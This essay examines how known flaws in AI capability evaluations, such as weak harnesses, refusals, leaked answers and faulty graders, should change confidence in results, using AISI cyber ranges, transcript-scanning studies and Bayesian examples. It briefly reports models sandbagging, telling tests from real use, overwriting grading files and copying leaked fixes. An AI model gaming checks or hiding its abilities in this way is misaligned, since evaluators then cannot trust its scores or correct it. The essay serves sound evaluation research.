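# How known flaws in capability evaluations should change confidence in their results

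## What a capability evaluation claims and where it can go wrong

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, as distinct from what it tends to do. Evaluators set the model a task, such as answering questions on virology or breaking into a simulated computer network, and record how often it succeeds. AI developers run these tests before they release a model, and so do outside bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government set up in 2023. Many evaluations measure ordinary usefulness, while others test for dangerous skills, such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping someone make a biological weapon.

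Developers base release decisions partly on evaluation results. Several have published frameworks with thresholds, which are levels of capability at which they have said they will add safeguards or stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes how two developers applied safeguards in 2025 after results they considered inconclusive. OpenAI treated GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as "High capability" for biological and chemical risk and switched on the matching safeguards as a precaution, while saying that it had no definitive evidence. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 protections; its tests had not shown that the model had reached the relevant threshold, but it could not rule out that further tests would.

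### Four steps from test to claim

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, divides the process of getting from a test result to a claim about danger into four steps: specify a risk metric, construct a proxy task, elicit the model's capabilities, and extrapolate.

A cyber test from late 2026 shows all four. AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) to date. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

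The risk measure is the real-world quantity someone worries about. Redwood Research's example is the number of backdoors (hidden ways in) a model inserts into a company's code each month. For Zero Energy, a natural choice is the chance that a model working alone could take over a well-defended company's network.

Nobody can responsibly measure that on a real company, so evaluators build and test a proxy task, which stands in for the real-world harm or skill. AISI simulated a fictional firm that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes three separate systems of Windows accounts and permissions, for corporate, management and research work, with signed or encrypted internal traffic and software on the machines to detect attacks. AISI did not deliberately build in a way through the network. The models started with network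 access but no login credentials, and had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research domain's main administrator account. A proxy task also needs a grader, the person or program that marks a run as passed or failed. Here the grader only has to check whether the hash matches, which leaves little room for dispute.

Elicitation is the prompting, tools, computing budget and fine-tuning (further training for the task) that evaluators use to bring out a model's best performance. Much of it is done through the harness, the software that gives a model its instructions, tools and memory during a test. AISI gave the models only the objective, tested them with their cyber safeguards off, and let them work for a long time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours and used 73.1 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. AISI still thought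 that a better harness, a bigger budget or human direction could improve the models' performance. The elicitation gap is the difference between the measured score and the score that better elicitation would have produced.

Extrapolation is the step from the proxy result back to the risk measure, and here that step is large. Zero Energy had no human defenders and no incident response. One important Windows protection was off because it worked badly inside the simulation. The network was small, with no cloud identity services and no real users. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre warns against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. He adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. The proxy is therefore easier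 to attack than some real targets and harder than others, so the extrapolation depends on the target.

A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines on the outside, so they began further in than AISI had intended. Part of the result is therefore an artefact, meaning it comes from the test's set-up and not from the model's capability. Whether this ruins the result depends on the claim. The runs cannot show that a model could get in from outside and then take over. They remain good evidence that a model with a foothold inside could do the rest, because the models still had no credentials and still had to defeat the internal defences. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That seems right for the attack from inside,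 where more effort could only have helped, but it does not hold for the whole attack from outside, because the models skipped part of it.

### A score and the claim drawn from it

The score in this case is 12 out of 12, whichever claim one draws from it. A score records what happened in particular runs under particular conditions, and a claim inferred from it can easily go beyond them. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* contains an unusually carefully worded claim. With 2.5 million tokens per task, in AISI's own set-up, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, so long as the tasks resemble those in AISI's suite. The shorter version, that the model "can do 16-minute cyber tasks", omits conditions that matter. AISI acknowledges that the token limit understates what models can do, but keeps it to compare models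 over time.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the thing a test is supposed to measure. The idea comes from psychology, which has long had to measure things nobody can observe directly, such as personality. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) applied it to 445 language model benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), with 29 expert reviewers. They followed each benchmark from the phenomenon of interest to the task, the scoring metric, and finally the claim based on the score. For GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer.

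The links were often weak. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In one example, questions came from an exam that bans calculators and uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict performance on larger numbers, where language models struggle. The pattern is hard to dismiss despite two limitations. The percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately, and the sample consists of conference papers up to 2024, not the private tests on which developers base release decisions.

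Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, complains that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were the capabilities themselves. He points out that users want to know whether a system can do mathematics, not how it scores on one test, and that many separate measurements should give a better estimate than any single one. Combining measurements helps with errors that differ from test to test, but does much less about an error that all the tests share.

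### Ability claims and inability claims

The claim that a model can do a given thing (an ability claim) needs different evidence from the claim that it cannot do it, or cannot do it well enough to be dangerous (an inability claim).

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. The three successes establish that the model could complete it under the test conditions, and the seven failures are evidence of how reliably it can do so.

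The same model failed to complete "Cooling Tower", a range built around operational technology, the systems that run industrial equipment. AISI declined to conclude that the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck on the ordinary IT sections and the range had barely tested its industrial skills. A month later, AISI reported that a newer version of the same model had solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. This does not prove that the April version could have done so with more help, but a claim that "Mythos Preview" could not complete the range would have been out of date within about a month unless it named the version tested.

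A claim that a model is unable to do something has to cover attempts that the evaluators never tested. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) sets the standard that the model could not perform the dangerous action even if it had sufficient motivation and nothing else stood in its way. Evaluators can argue this directly, by testing the action itself in conditions close to real use, or indirectly, by showing that the model lacks some skill the action requires. Both arguments assume that the model did its best, and Redwood Research lists reasons it might not. The model may have an aversion to harmful tasks that survives training, it may imitate a human when a less human strategy would work better, or it may sandbag, which means strategically underperforming to look safer than it is.

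*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) summarises the view of Luca Righetti, who puts the asymmetry the other way round. He argues that a model that fails a dangerous-capability test is probably safe with respect to that risk, while a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because a model that can answer questions about biology may still be unable to help a novice build a weapon. The two views disagree less than they seem to, because Righetti is concerned with extrapolating from the proxy to the real task. If the proxy is an easier part of the real task, a model that truly cannot do the proxy cannot do the real task either, while a model that can do the proxy may still fail at the rest. But a failed run shows that a model truly cannot do the proxy only if the elicitation was strong.

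Whether someone needs an ability claim or an inability claim depends on who has the burden of proof. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove that a model is dangerous, which requires ability claims. The same review contrasts him with Miotti and Wasil, who want developers to supply affirmative evidence of safety. When that evidence comes from capability tests, it consists of inability claims, which are harder to establish.

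### The flaws and their directions

Most known flaws damage an identifiable step and push the score in a predictable direction. In the table, "up" and "down" are relative to a sound version of the same test, except for a poor proxy, where they are relative to the real-world task.

| Flaw | Step it damages | Usual push on the score | How it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Elicitation | Down | Poor prompts, a basic harness or a small budget leave ability unused |
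| Refusals | Elicitation | Down | The model declines the task and the grader records a failure |
| Broken tools | Elicitation | Down | A fault in the harness stops the model from acting |
| Contamination | Proxy task | Up | The training data contain test questions or answers, so the model can recall what it should work out |
| Answer leaks | Proxy task | Up | The model comes across the answer during the test |
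| Guessing | Proxy task | Up | The format, often multiple choice, rewards luck or shortcuts |
| Grader errors | Proxy task (its marking) | Either way | The grader fails correct work or passes incorrect work |
| Poor proxy | Proxy task and extrapolation | Either way | The task is easier or harder than the real one, or needs different skills |

Several of these flaws can affect one field at once. Bengio and colleagues note that in cybersecurity, contamination can make benchmarks overstate performance, while poor elicitation can make them understate it; outside groups have reportedly built harnesses that revealed greater cyber capabilities than pre-release tests had found. A flaw can also have the opposite of its usual effect. The router fault in Zero Energy was the kind of technical breakdown that normally stops a model from working, but it helped the models.

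Flaws that raise scores weaken claims that a model has an ability, and flaws that lower scores weaken claims that it lacks one. A flaw can also strengthen the opposite claim. If a model fails even though the answers had leaked into its training data, the failure is stronger evidence that it lacks the skill. If it succeeds despite a poor harness, the harness is no reason to doubt the success. How much confidence should change depends on how probable the result would have been if the claim were false.

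### Why nobody can wait for a flawless test

Better tests would remove some of these flaws, but it would still be difficult to show that a system cannot perform a given task. Bengio and colleagues observe that this is hard to prove with high confidence because performance depends heavily on the particular examples and prompts. No test before release can anticipate every use. Even a red team (people or programs that try to make a model or its safeguards fail) may find nothing when real weaknesses exist. Testing has also become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. AISI itself has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe.

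Evaluators also have little time to perfect a test. Zero Energy took AISI five months to design, build and secure, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems could not reliably execute long, multi-stage attacks. Mythos Preview's three successes on The Last Ones came in April, and by December the two Astra models were solving a harder network in every completed run. A developer that spent a year perfecting a test would probably get precise results about a model it had already replaced.

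Bengio and colleagues call the resulting position an "evidence dilemma", because early action may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The usual compromise is a safety margin. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends that decision-makers treat results as lower bounds on capability and keep conservative margins. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes how developers set their tests to trigger an alert before a model reaches the dangerous threshold. They measure the gap in months or in "effective compute", roughly the computing power behind a model adjusted for better methods. A margin wider than the error protects against scores that are too low. If contamination has inflated the score, the same margin triggers the alert even earlier,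 for a model that may be further from the threshold than its score suggests.

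## Finding flaws in the records of a test

A safety margin is only useful if someone knows roughly how large the errors are and whether they raise or lower the score, and the score alone doesn't show either. A pass rate of 40% looks the same whether the model failed the other 60% of its runs because it lacked the skill, declined to try, or lost its tools halfway through. The evidence for telling these cases apart is mostly in the transcripts, the full records of each run, including the model's messages, tool calls and any visible reasoning.

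### Checking the design first

A reviewer who knows the flaws in a test's design knows what to look for in the transcripts. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for tests of agents, which are AI systems that use tools over many steps. The checklist has three parts. The first covers task validity, which requires that a model can solve the task if and only if it has the skill being tested. The second covers outcome validity, which requires that the grader passes a run if and only if the model solved the task. The third covers reporting, such as whether a benchmark's developers disclose its known weaknesses and give measures of statistical uncertainty.

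Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. The flaws made some scores too high and others too low. In the airline part of τ-bench, a customer-service test, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the grader passes any run on them that leaves the booking records unchanged. An agent that returned empty responses therefore scored 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. In OSWorld, which tests the use of ordinary software, changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks, which lowered one leading agent's score on that part by 28 percentage points.

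A checklist can show that a flaw is possible without showing that it affected a given result. In SWE-Lancer, a software engineering test, agents could overwrite the files that graded their work and score 100% without solving anything. Finding out whether a particular model did this requires checking its transcripts.

Some items on the checklist already depend on such records. For one item, developers look for odd patterns in trial runs. If agents keep failing easy tasks, the tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on difficult ones, there may be a shortcut. Zhu and colleagues found a fault of this kind in CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications. In practice runs, agents consistently passed one type of attack because they could reach the target server directly from inside the test's own network. Success rates fell by 10% once the team closed that route.

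### The seven steps

In April 2026, researchers from AISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the evaluation organisation METR and several other bodies set out a common procedure for examining transcripts. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking puzzles.

The first step is to state the purpose of the analysis, which here was to find out whether the scores could be trusted. The second is to gather the transcripts, scores and settings into a database. The team removed empty and incomplete runs at this stage. It is wise to count such runs before removing them, because a crash may be a symptom of the fault under investigation.

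The third step is to read some transcripts. The scores had been unexpectedly low, and the transcripts showed models declining key steps as "too dangerous" or stopping halfway. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found only a few of these cases, because models refuse in many different ways. The fourth step is to turn the suspicion into a question with observable signs. Here the question was whether refusals were causing the failures, and the signs included explicit refusals and drifting into irrelevant activity. Dubois and colleagues advise dealing with faults in the test environment before drawing conclusions about the model, since a model that fails because a tool is missing can appear to lack the skill being tested.

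The fifth step is to build a scanner, a program that searches transcripts for the chosen signs. The team had a language model sort each transcript into one of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. An early version sometimes carried on with the hacking task instead of grading the transcript, so the team rewrote the instructions. Dubois and colleagues also recommend making the scanner cite the relevant passage, because scanners sometimes report content that is not in the transcript.

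The sixth step is to compare the scanner's verdicts with human labels. The comparison should cover passed runs, failed runs and uncertain cases. It should also include transcripts that the scanner did not flag, because without them nobody would learn what it misses. The labellers should ideally know neither the scanner's verdict nor the result the researcher expects. The last step is to use the findings, for example by rerunning the tasks that the model refused or repairing a tool.

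### Choosing which transcripts to read

Few teams can read every transcript, so the choice of which to read matters. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading some in full and only the beginning and end of others, and they point to several places where faults tend to appear. A model that passes in very few steps may have found a shortcut. A run that reached its token limit, or came close to its message limit, may have failed because of a small budget or a broken tool. A model that solves hard tasks but fails easy ones is worth checking for the reasons Zhu and colleagues give. Tasks on which repeated attempts gave different results, and runs that only just passed or failed, are also worth checking because a small fault could have decided the outcome.

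Some of these searches need only a simple program, which can detect the standard wording of error messages such as "command not found". According to the UK AI Security Institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, the open-source tool Inspect Scout includes scanners for such errors, for refusals, and for signs that a model has identified the task as a test. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes how CAISI used similar tools to find cheating in its own evaluations.

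Reading suspicious transcripts is the quickest way to learn that a flaw exists. But the reviewer picked those transcripts for being odd, so estimating how common the flaw is also requires a random sample.

### A model that would not try

In *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute examined 6,390 transcripts from nine models, which each made ten attempts at each of 71 cyber tasks. Two unnamed developers, A and B, had released the models between February 2024 and May 2025. In each task, the model worked in a simulated Linux machine and had to find a hidden string of text, the flag. It had five tools, including one for submitting a proposed flag. A run ended when the model submitted the right flag, filled its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) or used 2.5 million tokens.

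In the headline results, newer models solved more tasks, and the newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once. AISI staff then read a sample of failed runs from ten tasks and used programs to measure all the transcripts.

The transcript lengths revealed the most serious fault. About 30% of the transcripts from a model labelled B4 were around 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually entered these refusals through the flag-submission tool, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts, and the grader could only record them as wrong answers.

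AISI concluded that it could not say whether B4 could solve the tasks it had not attempted. The flags B4 found still count, but its pass rate becomes a lower bound, and AISI thinks the true figure may have been much higher. The claim weakened most is that B4 could not do the tasks it left unsolved.

How much evidence remains for that claim depends on how the refusals were spread across tasks. If B4 had refused 30% of its runs at random, almost every task would still have had several real attempts, since the chance of refusing all ten attempts at a given task would be 0.3^10, or about six in a million. If it refused certain tasks every time, the test gives no evidence about whether it could do them. The second pattern seems more likely. AISI plotted one failed attempt at each of ten tasks that no model had solved, and B4 barely used its programming tools in seven of them. If so, dropping the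 refused runs would not fix the score, because the tasks B4 refused may have been harder or easier than the ones it tried.

Other models had milder versions of the problem. B5, the newest from its developer, solved 55% of the tasks, but 31% of its transcripts contained usage-policy warnings and 10% contained a stock refusal, so the 55% may well be too low. Some older models gave up partway and asked the user for help. Two reasoning models from developer A barely used their reasoning mode, although the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had set it to "high". AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a shorter account of the study, gives only the 10% figure for refusals, so someone who relied on it would miss the worst case.

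AISI ran its language-model scanners on only some of the transcripts and spot-checked the results without measuring their accuracy. It also didn't rerun B4 with better prompts, so nobody knows how many of the refused tasks the model could have solved. The model clearly did refuse tasks, though, because a plain text search also found refusals in 30% of B4's transcripts.

### How well scanners find flaws

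Scanning transcripts is much cheaper than reading them. AISI paid about £30 to search 90 long transcripts for one feature. However, scanners can miss cases. The refusal scanner that Dubois and colleagues built achieved an F1 score of 0.998, where F1 combines the share of real cases that a scanner finds with the share of its flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect. This score may make scanning look easier than it is, because refusals are fairly easy to define and the researcher who labelled the validation set had also helped to develop the scanner. The write-up also names GPT-5 as the scanner model in one sentence and credits the score to Sonnet 4 in the next, which matters because it advises validating a scanner again whenever the model changes.

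In July 2026, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues ran a harder test, reported in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*. They built scanners for four types of flaw from the Agentic Benchmark Checklist: access to the answer, failed tools, tasks open to guessing, and unclear instructions about the answer's format. Five people graded transcripts from 0 (no evidence of a flaw) to 3 (a flaw that changes whether runs pass), and a grade of 2 or more counted as a flaw. The team tuned the scanners on one set of transcripts, adding artificial flaws, such as environments that contained the solution, because natural ones were rare. It then froze the scanners and tried them on unseen tasks, including some from three benchmarks not used in the tuning.

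For the final comparison, people reviewed 742 transcripts. The sample deliberately included many that the scanners had flagged, and the team weighted the results to correct for this. The table shows the share of real flaws each scanner found (its sensitivity) and the share of its flags that reviewers confirmed.

| Flaw | GPT-5.4: flaws found | GPT-5.4: flags confirmed | Claude Sonnet 4.6: flaws found | Claude Sonnet 4.6: flags confirmed |
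|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the answer | 70% | 39% | 42% | 62% |
| Unclear answer format | 25% | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| Open to guessing | 93% | 62% | 44% | 69% |
| Failed tools | 74% | 16% | 17% | 12% |

The scanners found real faults. CORE-Bench tests whether models can reproduce published research, and one of its tasks was to run three programs and read the labels off the final graph. The labels were written in the plotting code, and GPT-5.4 read them there instead. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs to fix, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the human-written fix in the project's history and copied it, including the comments.

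Many of the false alarms occurred because the scanners lacked background on the test's purpose. The GPT-5.4 scanner often flagged missing software in CORE-Bench as a tool failure, although installing it is part of the task. In a customer-service test, it flagged a customer's ordinary replies as leaked answers. Both scanners flagged almost every run of CVE-Bench for access to the answer, because the goal of a hacking test is to obtain information one is not supposed to have. These errors support Dubois and colleagues' recommendation to give scanners this kind of background.

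The exact percentages are uncertain. The reviewers confirmed only ten tool failures, so the 74% could plausibly be anything from 42% to 100%. They could also see the scanners' verdicts while grading the final set, against the advice of Dubois and colleagues, which probably made them agree with the scanners more often. But Mohl and colleagues did little to optimize their scanners and regard the results as a rough lower bound.

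Agreement between scanners is not a substitute for human checking. In *Transect*, a paper about a newer transcript-analysis tool, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) warn that agreement shows a judgement is stable without showing that it is correct. For example, when Mohl and colleagues repeatedly ran the same GPT-5.4 scanner to look for access to the answer, its verdicts agreed with one another at 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement, but its agreement with the human graders on that set was only 0.50.

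Pilditch and colleagues also point out that analysts are free to choose the scanner model, the grading instructions and whether to judge single messages or whole runs, and that a series of defensible choices can lead to findings nobody else can reproduce. The choice of which log to read can matter too. In one AI research task they analysed, sub-agents to which the main agent had delegated work generated 89% of the total of about 13 million tokens, so a scanner that covered only the main agent would have missed most of what happened.

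No scanner can detect a flaw that leaves no trace in the transcript. When Mohl and colleagues planted the solution in the test environment, models often ignored it, so the transcripts showed little evidence of the flaw. A faulty grading program may not appear in the transcript either, so a scan that finds nothing does not replace an inspection of the test's code.

### How many transcripts are enough

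Suppose a reviewer reads a random sample of transcripts and finds no flaw of a given type. Mohl and colleagues worked out how large the sample must be to rule out a high rate of that flaw. Let *p* be the share of transcripts that contain the flaw and *s* the reviewer's sensitivity, meaning the chance of spotting the flaw in a transcript that contains it. The reviewer then finds the flaw in a randomly chosen transcript with probability *ps*, and finds nothing in *n* independent transcripts with probability (1 − *ps*)^*n*.

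To rule out a rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, this last figure must be no higher than 0.05 when *p* is 0.05. Mohl and colleagues assume that a careful human catches 80% of flaws. The condition is then 0.96^*n* ≤ 0.05, and dividing the logarithm of 0.05 by the logarithm of 0.96 gives 73.4, so 74 transcripts are enough. For a scanner that catches 50%, the condition is 0.975^*n* ≤ 0.05, which requires 119. They round these figures to 75 and 120. (They also give 99 and 199 transcripts, for sensitivities of 100% and 50%, as enough to rule out a rate of 2.5%. By their own formula those numbers fit a rate of 3%, and 2.5% would need 119 and 239.)

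The calculation assumes, among other things, that a person checks every flag, so false alarms do not count, and that the scanner has the stated sensitivity. But five of the eight figures in the table are below 50%. At the 17% sensitivity Sonnet 4.6 had for failed tools, the required sample grows from 119 transcripts to 351. Counting a flag from either scanner raises sensitivity to between 61% and 93%, depending on the flaw, so 120 transcripts would be enough if those estimates are right.

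Reviewers can easily overlook that attempts at the same task are not independent. Ten attempts at one broken task will probably all show the same fault, so reading all ten reveals little more than reading one. If 5% of tasks are broken and a reviewer reads all ten attempts at each of 12 tasks, there is a 54% chance (0.95^12) that none of the 120 transcripts comes from a broken task. The reviewer would be much more likely to find a broken task by reading one attempt at each of 120 tasks.

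A clean sample can also miss a flaw that affects up to 5% of runs. This is often tolerable for an average pass rate, because such a flaw can move the average by at most five percentage points. A clean sample is less reassuring when a claim rests on a few runs, so anyone relying on Mythos Preview's three successes on The Last Ones should read all three transcripts.

Measuring a scanner's sensitivity takes far more work than using it. Mohl and colleagues estimate that a useful measurement needs about 100 confirmed flaws, and if one transcript in ten contains the flaw, finding that many means reading about 1,000 transcripts. For a single test with transcripts of manageable length, it may be simpler to read 75 by hand. Reading 75 transcripts of 10,000 words each takes about 50 hours at 250 words a minute, and many of AISI's transcripts were longer than that.

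### Reading passes and failures alike

Reviewers who check only a model's failures, or only its passes, can bias its score even if every correction they make is right. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks, and the grader wrongly fails five of those and wrongly passes five others. The reported score is 50, which is correct. A reviewer who reads only the failures will find the five wrongly failed tasks and raise the score to 55, while one who reads only the passes will lower it to 45.

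This can happen without any dishonesty, because people tend to investigate results that surprise or disappoint them. A company has a reason to examine the failures if it wants to advertise its model's coding skill, and the passes if it hopes to show that the model is below a danger threshold. In the example from Dubois and colleagues, an unexpectedly low score prompted the closer look. AISI's first reading of its 6,390 transcripts covered only failed runs, which was a sensible way to look for refusals but could not have revealed leaked answers. AISI did make one check that bears on the passes. It found that no transcript had fewer than two messages from the model, so there were no instant solutions like those a lucky guess or a broken grader would produce.

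A review of only the failures or only the passes can still support a claim if it could have weakened that claim. Correcting failures can only raise a score, so if the score stays low after a thorough search for refusals, broken tools and wrongly failed answers, the claim that the model lacks the ability is stronger. Likewise, the claim that a model has the ability is stronger if its passes hold up after a search for leaks and shortcuts. But if reviewers remove doubtful passes without reading the failures, the lower score is not good evidence that the model is safe.

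When the score is meant as an estimate, or as a comparison between two models, the evaluator should decide in advance how many passes and failures to read for each model, choose them at random and apply the same standard to all. AISI recommends that evaluators publish the results of such checks with their scores, and that readers expect to see them. The most useful figures would be how many passes and failures the reviewers read, and how many verdicts they changed from pass to fail and from fail to pass.

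## How far a known flaw should move confidence

Suppose a model fails a test of a dangerous skill, and a reviewer reading the transcripts finds that the harness was poor. People often mention such a fault in a footnote and keep the conclusion, or else discard the result. Either can be right, depending on how probable the failure was with that harness if the model had the skill, and how probable it was if the model lacked it. Rough estimates of both probabilities are often good enough.

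### Which way the flaw points

In many cases, readers can judge how much a flaw matters without any arithmetic by asking whether it could have produced the same result if the claim were false. If so, the flaw is a rival explanation, and confidence in the claim should fall. Otherwise, the claim mostly stands.

A poor harness can make a capable model fail, but it does not make an incapable model pass, so it is a reason to doubt claims that a model lacks a skill. Claims that a model has a skill are more doubtful when answers have leaked, because leaked answers can let an incapable model pass but do not make a capable one fail.

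How far a known flaw should move confidence depends on the exact claim as well as on the flaw. For example, the router fault in Zero Energy could explain how a model succeeded without being able to break in from outside, but not how one succeeded without being able to defeat the internal defences.

This question is a shortcut because it covers only how probable the result is if the claim is false. A full answer also depends on how probable the result is if the claim is true.

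### A failure with a poor harness

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In its odds form it is a single multiplication:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 30% gives odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the claim is true divided by the probability of the result if the claim is false.

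A flaw changes the likelihood ratio. Usually nobody knows for certain whether the flaw affected the result, so the probability of the result is a mixture of two cases:

P(result | claim) = (1 − *f*) × P(result | claim, test sound) + *f* × P(result | claim, test broken)

Here *f* is the chance that the flaw took effect. Evaluators calculate the mixture twice, first assuming the claim is true and then assuming it is false, and divide the first result by the second. Depending on the flaw, they can estimate *f* by rerunning the test with a better harness, searching the training data for the questions, or having people regrade the answers.

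An evaluator tests whether a hypothetical model is capable of a particular cyberattack, meaning that it could carry out the attack with the prompting and tools that a determined attacker would use. Before the test, the evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that the model is capable. A capable model would fail 10% of the time with an adequate harness and 90% of the time with an inadequate one. An incapable model would fail 98% of the time with either harness and pass by luck the other 2%. The evaluator thinks there is a 40% chance that the harness was inadequate.

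The model fails the test. A capable model had a 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 90% = 42% chance of failing, and an incapable one had a 98% chance. The likelihood ratio for the claim that the model is capable is therefore 0.42/0.98, or 0.43. Multiplying this by the starting odds, also 0.43, gives odds of 0.18, which is a probability of 16%. If the test had been known to be sound, the failure would have lowered the probability to 4%.

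Accounting for the flaw almost quadruples the evaluator's estimate of the probability that the model is capable. But 16% is still well below 30%, so discarding the result would lose useful information.

If the model had passed, the flaw would hardly have mattered. Under the mixture, a capable model passes 58% of the time and an incapable one 2% of the time, so a pass is 29 times as likely from a capable model. A pass would therefore have put confidence that the model is capable at 93%, compared with 95% if the test were sound.

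The value of *f* has to be the chance of the flaw before anyone looks at the result. Failures are more common when the harness is poor, so seeing the model fail raises the chance that the harness was inadequate from 40% to 47%. The formula already accounts for this, so raising *f* because the model failed counts the same evidence twice.

Transcripts, by contrast, supply new evidence about the flaw. The evaluator can use the 4% figure if they show that the harness was adequate, and the 28% figure if they show that it was not. The 16% is an average of these two figures. A day reading transcripts will usually be more useful than a day arguing over whether *f* is 30% or 50%.

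The flaw may also be more likely in a capable model than in an incapable one. Sandbagging is the clearest case, since a model cannot hide a skill it lacks. The evaluator should then use separate values of *f* for capable and incapable models. In this example only the value for capable models matters, because incapable ones fail 98% of the time regardless.

### A pass with leaked answers

Now suppose the harness was fine, but the answers may have leaked into the training data. The evaluator thinks there is a 25% chance of a leak, and that an incapable model trained on the answers would pass 70% of the time. This estimate is below 100% because Mohl and colleagues found that models sometimes fail to use answers available to them. A capable model passes 90% of the time with or without the leak.

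Given a one-in-four chance of a leak, an incapable model would pass with probability 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 70% = 19%. The likelihood ratio for a pass is 0.90/0.19, or 4.7, so a pass raises the chance that the model is capable to 67%. Without the possibility of a leak, a pass would have raised that chance to 95%.

The possible leak barely affects how to read a failure, which leaves a 5% probability that the model is capable instead of 4%. The probability rises because a leak would let some incapable models pass, which makes a failure slightly weaker evidence of inability. A failure despite a leak is stronger evidence of inability only if nearly all capable models would pass after seeing the answers. With these numbers, they would have to fail less than about 3% of the time.

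| Test | Result | Probability if capable | Probability if incapable | Likelihood ratio | Chance the model is capable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Fail | 10% | 98% | 0.10 | 4% |
| 40% chance of a poor harness | Fail | 42% | 98% | 0.43 | 16% |
| 25% chance of a leak | Fail | 10% | 81% | 0.12 | 5% |
| Sound | Pass | 90% | 2% | 45 | 95% |
| 40% chance of a poor harness | Pass | 58% | 2% | 29 | 93% |
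| 25% chance of a leak | Pass | 90% | 19% | 4.7 | 67% |

### What a worthless test leaves behind

A test result provides no evidence about capability when a capable model and an incapable one are equally likely to produce it. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and confidence returns to its level before the test, which is 30% in the example. It does not jump to 70% or 90%, because the failure isn't evidence that the model is capable either.

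When critics show that a model failed only because of its harness, they remove a reason to think the model safe. They need other evidence to show that it is dangerous, which is easy to forget in an argument. AISI avoided this mistake with B4, the model that refused so many of its runs, by drawing no conclusion either way about the tasks B4 had not attempted.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, a proposal for making safety arguments more rigorous, work through a similar case. Engineers want to show that the program that marks their tests is reliable, and their evidence is that it performed well on the previous version of the system. But the requirements have since changed a little, and without further information the old record says nothing about the requirements that changed. To score the evidence, Bloomfield and Rushby use a measure due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, where *E* is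 the evidence and *C* the claim:

(P(*E* | *C*) − P(*E* | not *C*)) / (P(*E* | *C*) + P(*E* | not *C*))

Strong evidence scores close to 1, worthless evidence scores zero, and evidence against the claim scores below zero. The old record gets a zero. That seems slightly harsh, since the old record still bears on how the marking program handles the requirements that did not change. But the score should not be negative, because an out-of-date check on a marking program is no reason to think the program is faulty.

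A flaw can leave an evaluator with only the prior (the probability held before the test), so it helps to write the prior down before testing. Someone who reconstructs it afterwards already knows what the model did and may know which answer the company would prefer.

### How much weight the evidence keeps

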